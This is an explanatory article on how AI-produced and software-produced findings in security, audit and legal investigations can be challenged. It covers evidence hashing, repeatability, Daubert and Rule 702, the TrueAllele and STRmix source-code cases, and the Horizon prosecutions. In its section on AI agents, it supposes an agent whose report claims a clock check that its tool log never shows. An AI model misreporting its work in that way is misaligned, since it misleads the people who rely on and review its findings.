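# Contestability of AI-produced findings in security, audit and legal investigations

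## What a second party needs in order to challenge a finding

Contestability is the degree to which someone who did not produce a finding can test it and get it changed if it is wrong. A finding is a statement about what happened or what is wrong, drawn from evidence and offered for others to rely on. For example, an investigator might report that an intruder came in through a certain server, or an auditor that a payment has no invoice behind it. The proponent is the party that offers the finding. The second party is anyone who has reason to test it, such as a defendant, an audited company, the maintainer of a piece of software, or another examiner.

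Until recently, human specialists using fixed software tools produced nearly all findings in security, audit and legal investigations. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US standards agency NIST, found at least 11,000 digital forensic laboratories in the United States. AI agents now do part of this work, reading disk images, server logs, ledgers and source code and writing the report. Courts and standards bodies drew up most of the rules for checking such reports before these agents existed.

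In a hypothetical case, a customer list has leaked, and the company has an AI agent examine its file server logs. The agent reports that an employee's account copied a customer file at 02:14, and the company starts disciplinary proceedings.

That short sentence bundles several claims, and each can fail without the others. The server's clock may have been wrong, or the log may record times in another time zone. The log entry may come from a nightly backup program that runs under the employee's name. The file may be an empty template with a misleading title. And an account is not a person, since someone else may have had the password. To find out whether any of this happened, the employee's side would need:

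- the original evidence, meaning the logs themselves and preferably the server's disk, rather than the agent's summary of them
- proof that nobody has altered that evidence since the company collected it
- a record of the steps that led from the logs to the sentence about 02:14, including tools and settings
- a way to run those steps again, or to replace them with different steps and a different tool
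- the known error rate of the method: how often it reports a copy that never took place, and how often it misses something
- enough time, and somebody with the skill to use it
- a person or body with the power to change the result

None of these makes up for the lack of another. An employee who has two days to reply and no examiner can do little with a perfect copy of the logs. Time and skill are easy to underrate. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) used as its test case a phone that held 2,864 databases and 5,870 tables.

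### Contesting, explaining and appealing

*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on the regulation of AI in the public sector, distinguishes explainability from contestability. Explainability means providing information about a system's logic, main parameters and purpose. Contestability covers the ways people can challenge its decisions, such as control over the input data, requests for revision and audits. Policy texts often treat an explanation as if it were enough to let people contest a decision.

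Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They write about automated decisions on individuals, such as hiring, but their distinctions also apply to forensic findings. They separate contestability from justification, which concerns whether the model should be used at all and depends on its overall track record. If the company replies that its agent is right 98 times in 100, that justifies using the agent but gives the employee no information about what happened at 02:14. They also separate contestability from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Recourse does not apply to the employee's case, because changing future conduct cannot alter what happened that night.

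Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the result. For example, proof that the server's clock had drifted by an hour would justify a review, while proof that the backup program wrote the log entry would overturn the finding. Their definition uses the lower threshold, which makes sense for a rejected applicant who has little information. That threshold alone seems too low for findings that can lead to someone losing their job or liberty, because being able to start a review is of little use to a second party who can never win one.

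They also point out that the institution and the party challenging its finding are adversaries. The institution may prefer that nobody finds its errors, and it can choose which explanations to hand over. In a forensic investigation, a company could similarly disclose the three log lines its agent cited and withhold the thousands around them.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a more formal reason to doubt that explanations suffice. The standard explanation methods it examines show how a machine-learning model's output would change if the inputs were slightly different. Combined with a person's common sense, such an explanation can prove that the model goes wrong somewhere near that person's case, but not that it went wrong in the case itself. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that can prove this: wrong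 input data, further evidence that the system never considered, and disagreement among models that are equally well supported. In the employee's case, a misread time zone would be wrong input, and a door record placing the employee elsewhere might be evidence the system never considered.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance that a model is mistaken, based on disagreement among models. Suppose the developer could just as well have ended up with any model from a set, and a share *q* of those models answers yes about a given person while the rest answer no. Whichever answer the data warrant, the models that give the other one are mistaken. The chance that the chosen model is mistaken is therefore at least the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. If three of ten equally good models clear the account, the estimated chance of error is at least 30 per cent. The proof assumes that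 the input data are accurate and that there is no good reason to prefer the model actually used. If all ten models agree, the lower bound is zero, but they may still all be wrong.

A right of appeal depends on institutions rather than information. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes its parts as an accessible channel for the challenge, impartial reconsideration within a known time, and a remedy. Inside a company, this could mean an appeal unit separate from the people who made the decision, with an outside ombudsman or tribunal above it. In European law, Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing, though the regulation barely specifies what the right includes. The right might not cover the employee if a human manager reads the agent's report and then decides. However, Freiesleben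 and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the word "decision" broadly in a 2023 case on credit scoring.

### Keeping the evidence intact

Digital forensics, the examination of computers and their data for evidence, has established ways to meet the first few needs on the employee's list. Looking at a computer can change it. Williams (2012), in *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence*, the guide of the British police chiefs' association, warns that operating systems alter, add and delete stored data, and that the user may not notice. Examiners therefore work on an image, a bit-for-bit copy that includes deleted material. They usually make it through a device that blocks any writing to the original.

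When data sit on a remote machine that nobody can image, the British guide allows direct access, provided that the person accessing the data is competent to do so and can explain the consequences to a court. A file server that a company rents from a cloud provider may be such a machine.

To show that a copy matches the original, examiners compute a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file that changes if any part of the file changes. If two hashes differ, the files differ, but there is a small chance that two different files share the same hash. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2016) puts this chance at 1 in 2^(n/2) for a hash of *n* bits, or about 1 in 18 billion billion for a 128-bit hash. This is a cautious estimate for any two given files.

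The arithmetic covers only the method, not the program that carries it out. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results*, a guide from an American working group of forensic practitioners, gives the example of badly written hashing software that returns the same hash for every file beginning with a certain symbol. The guide also explains that two imaging tools can produce images with different hashes from a failing disk even when both are working correctly, because they may skip different amounts of readable data around the damaged spots.

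A hash also can reveal only changes made after it was computed. If an administrator edited the server log at nine and the company hashed it at ten, the hash will match the edited version. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that changes meant to mislead an examiner can be hard to detect, and that detecting them depends on the examiner's skill.

The chain of custody is the paper counterpart of the hash. It records who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes detecting an alteration from showing who made it. Hashes can detect an alteration, but showing who made it requires digital signatures, which each custodian creates with a private key. Keeping the record on a ledger shared among many parties removes the need to trust any single custodian, but reviews of blockchain proposals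 report that many are never used outside the laboratory.

In the 02:14 case, the company is both the custodian and the accuser, the arrangement that most needs an outside check. A simple check is for the company to give the employee's side a hash of the logs on the day it collects them. Any later change to the logs would then show up as a mismatch.

### The same result from the same record

Even if a log is unaltered, the agent may have misread it. Forensic standards address this through two kinds of repetition. ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), defines repeatability as getting the same test results in the same testing environment, with the same computer, hard drive and mode of operation. It defines reproducibility as getting the same results in a different environment, with a different computer or operator.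 In practice, reproducibility means that other people using other tools reach the same result.

However, the standard covers the handling of evidence only up to preservation. It expressly excludes analysis, which includes the disputed finding that "the account copied the file at 02:14". A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the analysis and interpretation of digital evidence* (2015), covers analysis and includes guidance on recording enough information for independent scrutiny.

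The third of four principles in British police guidance (ACPO, 2012) is that investigators should keep a record of every process they apply to digital evidence, and that an independent third party should reach the same result by following that record. Williams adds that the prosecution bears the burden of showing that the evidence is the same as when the police first took possession of it. According to the guide's catalogue entry, a national standards board reviewed it in March 2021 and deemed it current.

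*Computer forensics and the ACPO guide*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, discusses a softer wording, in which the third party should "where possible" achieve the same "or comparable" result. The extra words would matter a good deal with agents, because two runs might trace an incident to the same account after searching different logs, and somebody would have to decide whether those results are comparable.

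Repeatability is of limited use to a second party challenging a finding. SWGDE's guide distinguishes random errors, which scatter around the truth, from systematic errors, which come from flaws in the software and recur whenever the same condition does. A faulty program given the same input will usually produce the same wrong output. The guide gives the hypothetical example of a tool that reads a browser history and reports that someone searched for "how to murder your wife" 75 times. The person ran that search once, but the tool gave it the count for the next item in the file, "history of Rome". Running the tool again would repeat the mistake, while a different tool or a careful reading of the raw file would catch it. Rerunning the proponent's procedure can expose a false or careless account of what it produced, but exposing a flaw in the procedure itself requires independent tools.

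Human examiners do not reliably meet the standard either. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same evidence, and Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that consistency between them was low. The scenario, a leak of confidential information, was close to the employee's. The examiners had a 3-gigabyte file and four to five hours for the analysis and report, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*. The researchers also varied what they told the examiners about the suspect. Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* reports that those who believed the suspect might be innocent found the least evidence of guilt, and those who had heard of a strong motive found the most.

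OJJDP's *Evaluating Digital Forensic Expert Witnesses*, a US government article for attorneys, nonetheless describes the hallmark of the field as one examiner's ability to replicate another's work with the same results. That is truer of tool output than of judgement. An AI agent that gives different answers on different days should be compared with the 53 examiners as well as with the ideal of exact replication.

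### What judges ask of expert methods

Courts must follow rules of evidence that a company's disciplinary panel can ignore, and their tests are the most developed public account of what the party offering evidence owes the other side. The oldest American test, which New York still applies, comes from the 1923 case *Frye v. United States*. Aguiar's *An Analysis of the Frye Standard* quotes a version from New York case law, in which judges ask whether accepted techniques, properly performed, generate results that the scientific community generally accepts as reliable.

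Federal courts moved to a broader inquiry after the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) lists the five factors judges consider under Daubert: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. A widely used method with an unmeasured error rate could be admitted under Frye because of its popularity, but under Daubert the missing rate counts against it.

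The governing text in federal courts is the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023). A qualified expert may give an opinion if the proponent shows the judge that four things are more likely true than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact
- the testimony rests on enough facts or data
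- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

The phrase about likelihood was added to Rule 702 in December 2023. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* explains that courts had widely misapplied the rule and that the amendment was meant to correct them. The change helps second parties, who do not have to prove a method unreliable to keep the testimony out. The fourth requirement is the hardest for the 02:14 finding to meet, because even if the agent had a good general record, the company would still have to show that the method worked on these logs that night. Rule 702 also assumes an expert witness, and a US drafting committee has proposed a separate Rule 707 for machine output offered without one.

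Digital forensics has always had trouble with the error-rate factor. Copying and hashing have error rates near zero, while software bugs appear only under particular conditions, which an average rate conceals. SWGDE therefore recommends that examiners name the likely sources of error, explain how they addressed each, and give a rate only where one makes sense. NIST (2022) reports tests of more than 250 widely used forensic tools, most of which worked with only minor anomalies, but notes that testing every combination of tool and evidence source is not feasible. Less data exists on the examiners who use the tools. Forensic Resources' *Results from a Black Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* tells defence lawyers that accuracy varies a great deal between examiners and that complete information about it does not exist, points they may raise under Rule 702 or Daubert.

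### Why agents strain these standards

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to text. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, in which it plans, picks a tool, reads what the tool returns and picks the next step. Because the agent chooses its own steps, there may be no written procedure for a second party to repeat, only a record of that run, if anyone kept one. A second run may take different steps and reach a different answer, since models hosted by a provider can respond differently to identical input. The final report is also generated text, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that it matches the steps the agent took. The agent in the 02:14 case might write that it had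 checked the server's clock against an outside source when the record of its tool calls contains no such check. A human examiner can also misreport, but a lawyer can question the examiner under oath.

Engineers are working on the repetition problem, and *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) cites several 2026 projects on replaying agent runs. An exact replay would establish what the agent did but not whether it was right, just as rerunning the browser-history tool returns 75 searches again without establishing that the count is correct.

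Error rates are even scarcer. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence and cyber investigation. More than twenty named hallucination, the generation of false content, as a reliability concern. Only one measured it end to end in a system built for open-source intelligence, and it reported a rate of 4 per cent under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

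Khatiwala and colleagues built a better-documented system, in which a language model extracted names, addresses, messages and other items from the phone's databases. They gave every row an identifier built from a hash of its location plus the table name and row number, and each extracted item kept the identifier of its row. Of 42 items the model extracted from 2,000 rows, 40 were correct when checked against the published solutions to a forensic contest. They also report 100 per cent recall, meaning that the system missed nothing, but they assumed that figure rather than measuring it. This would matter to an accused employee, because the assumed recall would still be 100 per cent if an agent overlooked the backup program's log entry.

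The model in this system also "refines" what it finds, correcting inconsistencies and reconstructing missing values. In the paper's example, a row from a Snapchat database holds an email address that begins "heisenbergercarro". In the refined output, the address begins "heisenbergcarro" and has the top confidence score of 10. Either the model dropped two letters or someone mistyped the example. In a real case, the shorter address could belong to a different person, and the second party could find the change only by tracing the identifier back to row 114 of the original table.

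## DNA-matching software and the fight over its source code

Well before AI agents began writing reports, courts were arguing over forensic software whose output nobody can check by eye. Many of these disputes concern probabilistic genotyping, in which a program estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The American cases mainly involve three programs. TrueAllele comes from Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, and STRmix from two forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia. New York City's medical examiner built the third, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and later withdrew it.

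### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

A laboratory reads DNA at a couple of dozen fixed places on the genome, called loci. At each locus a person carries two variants, or alleles, one from each parent, and an instrument plots them as peaks on a chart. If the DNA comes from one person, an analyst can compare the chart with a suspect's profile by hand. But a swab from a gun may hold traces of three or four people whose alleles overlap. Some alleles drop out because there is too little DNA, and contamination and the copying process add false peaks. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a murder case, the trial judge had to decide whether to admit STRmix results, and he explained that manual interpretation can handle little more than a simple two-person mixture (Lemieux, 2025).

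The programs report a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the same chart:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the suspect contributed) / P(evidence if an unrelated person contributed instead)

Suppose the sample shows two alleles at one locus, and the suspect has both. If the suspect contributed, the chance of seeing that result might be 0.8, because the test sometimes misses an allele. If a stranger contributed, it might be 0.02, because few people carry that pair. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40. If two other, independent loci give ratios of 25 and 10, the combined ratio is 40 × 25 × 10 = 10,000.

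People easily misread this number as the odds that the suspect left the DNA. To get those odds, one multiplies the ratio by the prior odds, which are based on the rest of the evidence. With a ratio of 10,000, prior odds of 1 to 100 become 100 to 1. But if the suspect is one of a million people who might equally well have left the DNA, the odds rise only to about 1 to 100, and the suspect is probably not the source.

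The ratio also depends on the assumption that the alternative source of the DNA is an unrelated person. In the Caneiro case, the laboratory was comparing samples with the profiles of five relatives (the defendant and four victims), and relatives share many alleles. Keith Inman, a defence expert, testified that the calculation may overstate the case against a man who never touched an object if his father and sister did. A second party can therefore ask, without disputing the code, what the ratio becomes when the alternative is a brother instead of a stranger.

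### Random sampling and reruns

A complex DNA mixture has too many possible explanations for a program to try them all, so STRmix samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from a random combination of genotypes and DNA amounts, proposes changes, and tends to keep those that fit the measured peaks better. It uses the first 100,000 accepted steps only to reach plausible combinations. After that, it counts how often it visits each combination and converts the counts into weights between 0 and 1, which go into the likelihood ratio.

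Because the path is random, two runs on the same data can give slightly different ratios. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a federal court in Minnesota found this variation very small, and Lemieux agreed that it did not make STRmix unreliable. Defence lawyers in another New Jersey case alleged that TrueAllele was likely to return vastly different ratios for the same sample. Both positions depend on how widely runs vary on known samples, and on whether the variation would alter the conclusion. Variation between 9,000 and 11,000 would not alter it, but variation between 2 and 9,000 would. To contest a result, the second party therefore needs a measured spread from tests that others can repeat, rather than identical output from every run. The same would apply to an AI agent whose runs differ.

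At the Caneiro hearing, Christopher Godin, a defence lawyer trained on STRmix, reran the program on a laptop in court while Danielle Reed, the analyst who had reported the original results, confirmed each step. With the same data and settings he got identical output, presumably because a computer's random numbers repeat when they start from the same seed. He then tested a person whom Reed had excluded from one of the samples. The program returned a ratio of 9,730 in favour of including that person, which was below the laboratory's reporting threshold.

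Reed feared that she had made a mistake. After a recess, she traced the discrepancy to a laboratory policy that had let analysts exclude someone based on a locus where one allele was only a placeholder. The laboratory had since abandoned the practice. The rerun had revealed a human choice that no one would have found by reading the source code.

### *State v. Pickett*

A defendant who cannot run or inspect the program is in a weaker position than Godin was. Corey Pickett was in that position in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a case before the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division. In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Pickett and another man nearby, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's escape route. Traditional DNA analysis tied Pickett to the mask, but the samples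 from the guns were too poor for that method. Cybergenetics ran the remaining data through TrueAllele and identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver.

No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, so the prosecution had to meet the *Frye* test of general acceptance. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code (the human-readable instructions that programmers write) and any outside code it depended on. It also asked for records of the program's design, testing, bugs and changes; the data behind the validation studies, including unexpected results; and the state laboratory's case file.

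Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret. At least ten other groups had developed similar software, and a competitor could profit from a copy. The defence already had more than thirty validation studies and publications, and could test the program online. He added that the code ran to about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical text, which a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through. The company was nonetheless willing to allow an inspection on these terms:

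- one defence expert could view the code at a time and place of the company's choosing, under supervision and on video
- the expert could bring no phone or storage device and could take notes only by hand, handing them over afterwards
- any breach, even a negligent one, would carry automatic liability of $1 million, and the defence would have to buy $3 million of insurance

Cybergenetics later gave up its claim to the notes but kept the handwriting rule and the liability. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's software expert, objected that these terms prevented him from compiling or running the program, or emailing the biologists and statisticians whose help he would need. The defence proposed its own order, which barred competitors and kept the material under seal but let the expert use software tools and copy relevant lines into a report. The trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020,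 and three appellate judges reversed that decision on 3 February 2021.

The Appellate Division accepted that the code was a trade secret. But it held that intellectual property law protects companies from competitors and gives them no right to conceal relevant information from a defendant at a reliability hearing. As an example of a protective order that could serve both sides, the judges pointed to the model order that a federal court in northern California uses in patent cases. That order allows experts to print portions of code and imposes no automatic fine.

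Much of the judges' reasoning concerned which scientific fields had to accept TrueAllele. TrueAllele combines several disciplines, and the judges treated computer science as one of them. Geneticists might accept the mathematics without knowing whether the program carried it out correctly. The prosecution had 36 validation studies, but peer-reviewed journals had published only seven. Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the other, and none of the studies examined the code. The civil rights group Upturn added that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

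Precedent did not persuade the New Jersey judges either. Eighteen courts had refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code. The first court to rule on the program's admissibility, in Pennsylvania in 2012, had relied on two studies without mentioning Perlin's part in both. Later courts relied on that ruling, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards". Perlin had calculated that reading the code would take eight years, so the judges also reasoned that a visit with pen and paper could hardly be enough.

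Under the ruling, a defendant can get a copy of the code only by showing a particular need for it. The trial judge then weighs whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how a court order could protect the company's property; and any circumstances particular to the case. Pickett met the test largely because Adams had explained in 24 pages what he needed and why.

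Thirteen days later, the county prosecutor asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the opinion rested on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that the prosecutor argued that testing, not code review, uncovers errors. The prosecutor also cited eight cases in which courts elsewhere had found that they could evaluate TrueAllele without the code. The prosecution took similar arguments to the state Supreme Court, but the decision remained good law. In the Caneiro case, the parties negotiated protective orders for STRmix's code, and Lemieux cited *Pickett* for the purpose of such a review.

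### What inspection has turned up

The *Pickett* judges relied heavily on two accounts of rival programs, the first of which is better supported than the second. After a federal judge ordered the release of FST's code, reviewers found a step that removed loci from the calculation when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. FST did not notify users when it removed loci, and neither its publications nor its validation materials described the step. The Appellate Division concluded that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt. By then, prosecutors had used the program in thousands of cases.

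In a paper quoted by Forensic Magazine, STRmix co-creator John Buckleton and his colleagues dispute how much this mattered. They call the routine "minor and largely innocuous" and say they "rediscovered" it by testing before confirming it in the code. Adams had already found it by reading the code. Even if the effect was small, the program in use differed from the one in the published studies, and a defendant could not have learned this from those studies.

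In 2015, Queensland authorities confirmed that a coding error in STRmix had affected DNA evidence in criminal cases. The *Pickett* opinion states that independent analysts reviewing the code found false results in 60 cases. A brief from two software experts, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, added that 24 of those cases needed new likelihood ratios. But the opinion later acknowledges that testing had revealed the STRmix errors first, and a footnote cites a newspaper report that the old and new ratios appeared to be the same. In its published reply, STRmix (2021) disputed the figure of 60 and maintained that code review had found none of its errors and that none had affected a trial. Heimdahl had taken his account from newspapers, and when he testified in the Caneiro case, Lemieux found that cross-examination had proved it inaccurate. The Queensland error is poor evidence for the value of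 reading code, though it shows that a fault can survive in casework for nearly three years.

A third method of inspection got less attention. STRmix can write out every step of its calculations, and Steven Myers, a criminologist at the California Department of Justice, found three coding errors by redoing many of those calculations by hand. The record was detailed enough that he did not need the source code. This weakens one argument in *Pickett*, that nobody can independently calculate such a program's output, at least for software that keeps a full record.

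The defence can also compare programs. Lemieux cites research by Sarah Riman and colleagues showing that different programs can assign different likelihood ratios to the same DNA profile. Each program makes its own assumptions about how peaks vary and alleles drop out, so a difference does not prove that either has a bug, but it shows a jury that the figure depends on those assumptions. If one program returns 50 and another 50,000, the defence can question the expert about the gap even though both numbers favour the prosecution.

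### Reading the code or testing the program

"Lawyers read, scientists test," Perlin told Forensic Magazine, comparing source code to a car's blueprints and saying it was better to drive the car. This is a serious argument, because nobody can read a very large program and predict everything it will do, whereas a test on samples of known composition measures the result that the court will rely on. A commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics took this view in 2016. It did not consider code review useful for establishing facts in court, though it recommended making code available on request from the legal system. Even Heimdahl, who favours code review, wrote that people find most bugs "through serendipity".

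The *Pickett* judges thought likelihood ratios unusually hard to test. A laboratory can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood sample, but no instrument measures the true likelihood ratio of a swab. The judges were right about a single swab, but testers can check the ratios over many samples. Any result that gives a ratio of 10,000 or more is, by definition, at least 10,000 times less probable if a stranger contributed than if the suspect did. The probabilities of all such results add up to at most 1 if the suspect contributed, so they add up to at most 1 in 10,000 if a stranger did. If a laboratory compares its mixtures with a million strangers and many more than 100 of them score 10,000 or higher, the program is producing ratios that are too high.

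Developers and laboratories have run large tests of this kind. One study pooled 2,825 mixtures of three to six people from 31 laboratories and compared them with about 20 million false contributors. Every ratio above 10,000 for a false contributor involved someone whose alleles overlapped heavily with the mixture, as expected of a sound program. Riman and colleagues, who also counted weaker results, found that the ratio favoured inclusion for 1.35 per cent of false contributors and exclusion for 2.07 per cent of true ones. In the FBI's study the figures were 0.1 and 6.1 per cent. The first figure rose to 1.7 per cent when analysts assumed one contributor too many, so a defendant has reason to ask how the analyst chose the number of contributors.

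Those who want the source code reply that tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. A program may handle two similar samples through different branches of its code, so a correct answer for one does not guarantee a correct answer for the other. A later update may also introduce a fault that tests of the old version could not catch. FST had been through several validation studies, but its hidden step became public only through the code.

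Reading the code and testing the software also work better together. The Appellate Division quotes the legal scholar Natalie Ram, who reports that computer scientists consider black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, the least powerful method available. A tester who can see the code can use it to decide what to test. For example, someone who has read the line about 0.97 can build a sample that crosses that threshold, which a tester without the code could do only by luck. Adams therefore asked for a version he could run as well as the text of the code.

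Black-box testing also needs public data, and two national reviews found too little of it. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reported in 2016 that the evidence supported the basic validity of probabilistic genotyping within a limited range, which it expected to grow. PCAST asked for groups independent of the developers to evaluate both the methods and whether the software implemented them correctly. The 31-laboratory study was a response to that report, but at least one of three STRmix developers was an author on 95 of the more than 100 peer-reviewed articles relating to the program.

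The other review was NIST's *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, by Butler, Iyer and colleagues. Its 2021 draft started from the principle that using a method appropriately requires knowing its limits. ISHI News' *NIST Publishes Review of DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods* quotes the draft's conclusion that there was not enough public data for outsiders to assess how reliable the practice was, including the software. NIST received 63 sets of comments, totaling almost 450 pages, and took newer studies into account in the final 2024 version. The draft's conclusion is a problem for the testing side, because if laboratories keep their validation data to themselves, a defendant has to take the tests on trust, as Pickett had to take the code on trust.

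### STRmix after a code review

In the Caneiro case, the defence got the access that Pickett had fought for. Adams had three days with the code of STRmix version 2.5.11 in November 2022. He could not build a working copy, partly because he lacked a licence file, and the judge found that he had not asked the developers for help. A second expert, Paul Martin, read both versions at issue, 2.5.11 and 2.8.0. He thought the code was professional, though the older version lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. But the defence had not hired him to look for bugs, and he never examined the code while it was running.

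The defence conceded that its experts had found no bugs. After twelve days of testimony and argument, Lemieux admitted the results in March 2025, under a standard close to *Daubert* that New Jersey had adopted two years earlier. He acknowledged that surviving a code review does not prove a program reliable. That seems right, since a failed attempt to run the program and a quick reading reveal little about what a thorough review would find. Time was also short for testing. Inman had the state police laboratory's raw validation data, which had taken thousands of hours to compile, and wanted six more months to finish analysing it.

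Some of the samples could be checked against manual analysis. A different laboratory, working by hand, had already identified one person as the source of DNA on a pair of jeans, and STRmix gave likelihood ratios in the sextillions and septillions for the same person. Lemieux found it hard to imagine a better demonstration of reliability. The agreement is good evidence that STRmix is reliable for strong samples, but analysts use it mainly for samples they cannot interpret by hand.

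The defence also argued that STRmix was a safety-critical system, like an aircraft's controls, and needed the independent checking that engineers require of such systems. Lemieux disagreed. He reasoned that brake failure causes immediate harm, whereas a wrong DNA result goes through cross-examination and a jury before it can lead to a conviction. His argument for accepting less checking beforehand therefore depends partly on the defence being able to find errors. That safeguard is weaker for a defendant who has no trained lawyer, no expert or no access to the program. A jury convicted Caneiro in 2026, and Lemieux denied a new trial that April (Lemieux, 2026, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*).

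Courts elsewhere have continued to admit evidence from such software. In September 2025, a New York judge allowed hair evidence analyzed with another program, IBDGem, in the Gilgo Beach murder case, Newsday reported. In a case decided by a New York state court in 2025, prosecutors defended STRmix by citing how many laboratories had adopted it and how many courts had approved it.

New Jersey's Supreme Court has since given that kind of argument less weight in a fingerprint case. On 29 June 2026 it ordered a hearing on whether the fingerprint evidence in a burglary trial met the state's reliability standard, according to Mealey's *Hearing On Admissibility Of Fingerprint Evidence Ordered By N.J. Supreme Court* (2026), though it left the conviction in place. Criminal Legal News reports that the four federal appeal rulings the prosecution cited all predated the PCAST report, so the court reasoned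 that they could not have considered later error-rate studies.

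## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions and the presumption that computers work

Horizon was accounting software that did not use AI. The state-owned Post Office began installing it in branches across the United Kingdom in 1999. For years, the Post Office relied on Horizon's figures to accuse sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of those branches, of theft and false accounting. *Technology in disputes* (2025), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, puts the number of convictions at over 900.

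The scandal drew attention to a rule of evidence in England and Wales under which criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The rule covers far more than accounts. In *Pickett* and *Caneiro*, by contrast, the prosecution had to persuade an American judge that its DNA software was reliable.

### Section 69 and its repeal

Until 2000, anyone who wanted to rely on a computer document in an English criminal case had to vouch for the computer. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. It required proof of two things:

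- that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer
- that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy

This test could be easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that a store detective's account of how a shop's tills worked was enough to admit the till rolls, without evidence from a computer expert.

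The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. The Law Gazette reports that it had concluded the section served "no useful purpose". The commission had accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the commission's conclusions incorrect. Horizon supports that criticism, since its faults could change a branch's balance by thousands of pounds without any warning on the screen.

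Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the common-law presumption took its place the following year. The presumption is rebuttable. According to the Ministry of Justice, if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on it must prove that it was. On paper that is a low threshold, closer to what Huang and Grote would require to trigger a review than to what would overturn a result. When an MP asked in May 2022 whether the government would reassess the presumption, the justice minister James Cartlidge replied that it had no such plans, partly because the presumption was rebuttable (Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022)).

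### Evidence that only the other side held

At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If Horizon's figure for cash was £30,000 and the safe held £26,000, the branch had a shortfall of £4,000. Someone might have stolen the money, a clerk might have handed a customer too much, or the software might have recorded a transaction wrongly. Counting the cash again could not show which had happened.

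One software fault came to light in 2015 at a branch serving Dalmellington in Scotland. The screen froze while a member of staff was confirming receipt of a cash delivery. Each further press of Enter silently recorded the same delivery again, creating a £24,000 discrepancy.

A sub-postmaster who wanted to show that something similar had happened in another branch first needed the full record of transactions and keystrokes. The branch terminal showed only a limited recent history. Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, held the complete audit data and supplied extracts to the Post Office on request, under a contract that set an annual quota. Sub-postmasters could not order extracts directly.

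Fujitsu's support staff had evidence about whether Horizon could make such a mistake. They kept a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to deal with them, and records of individual incidents. Sub-postmasters could see neither, and helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble.

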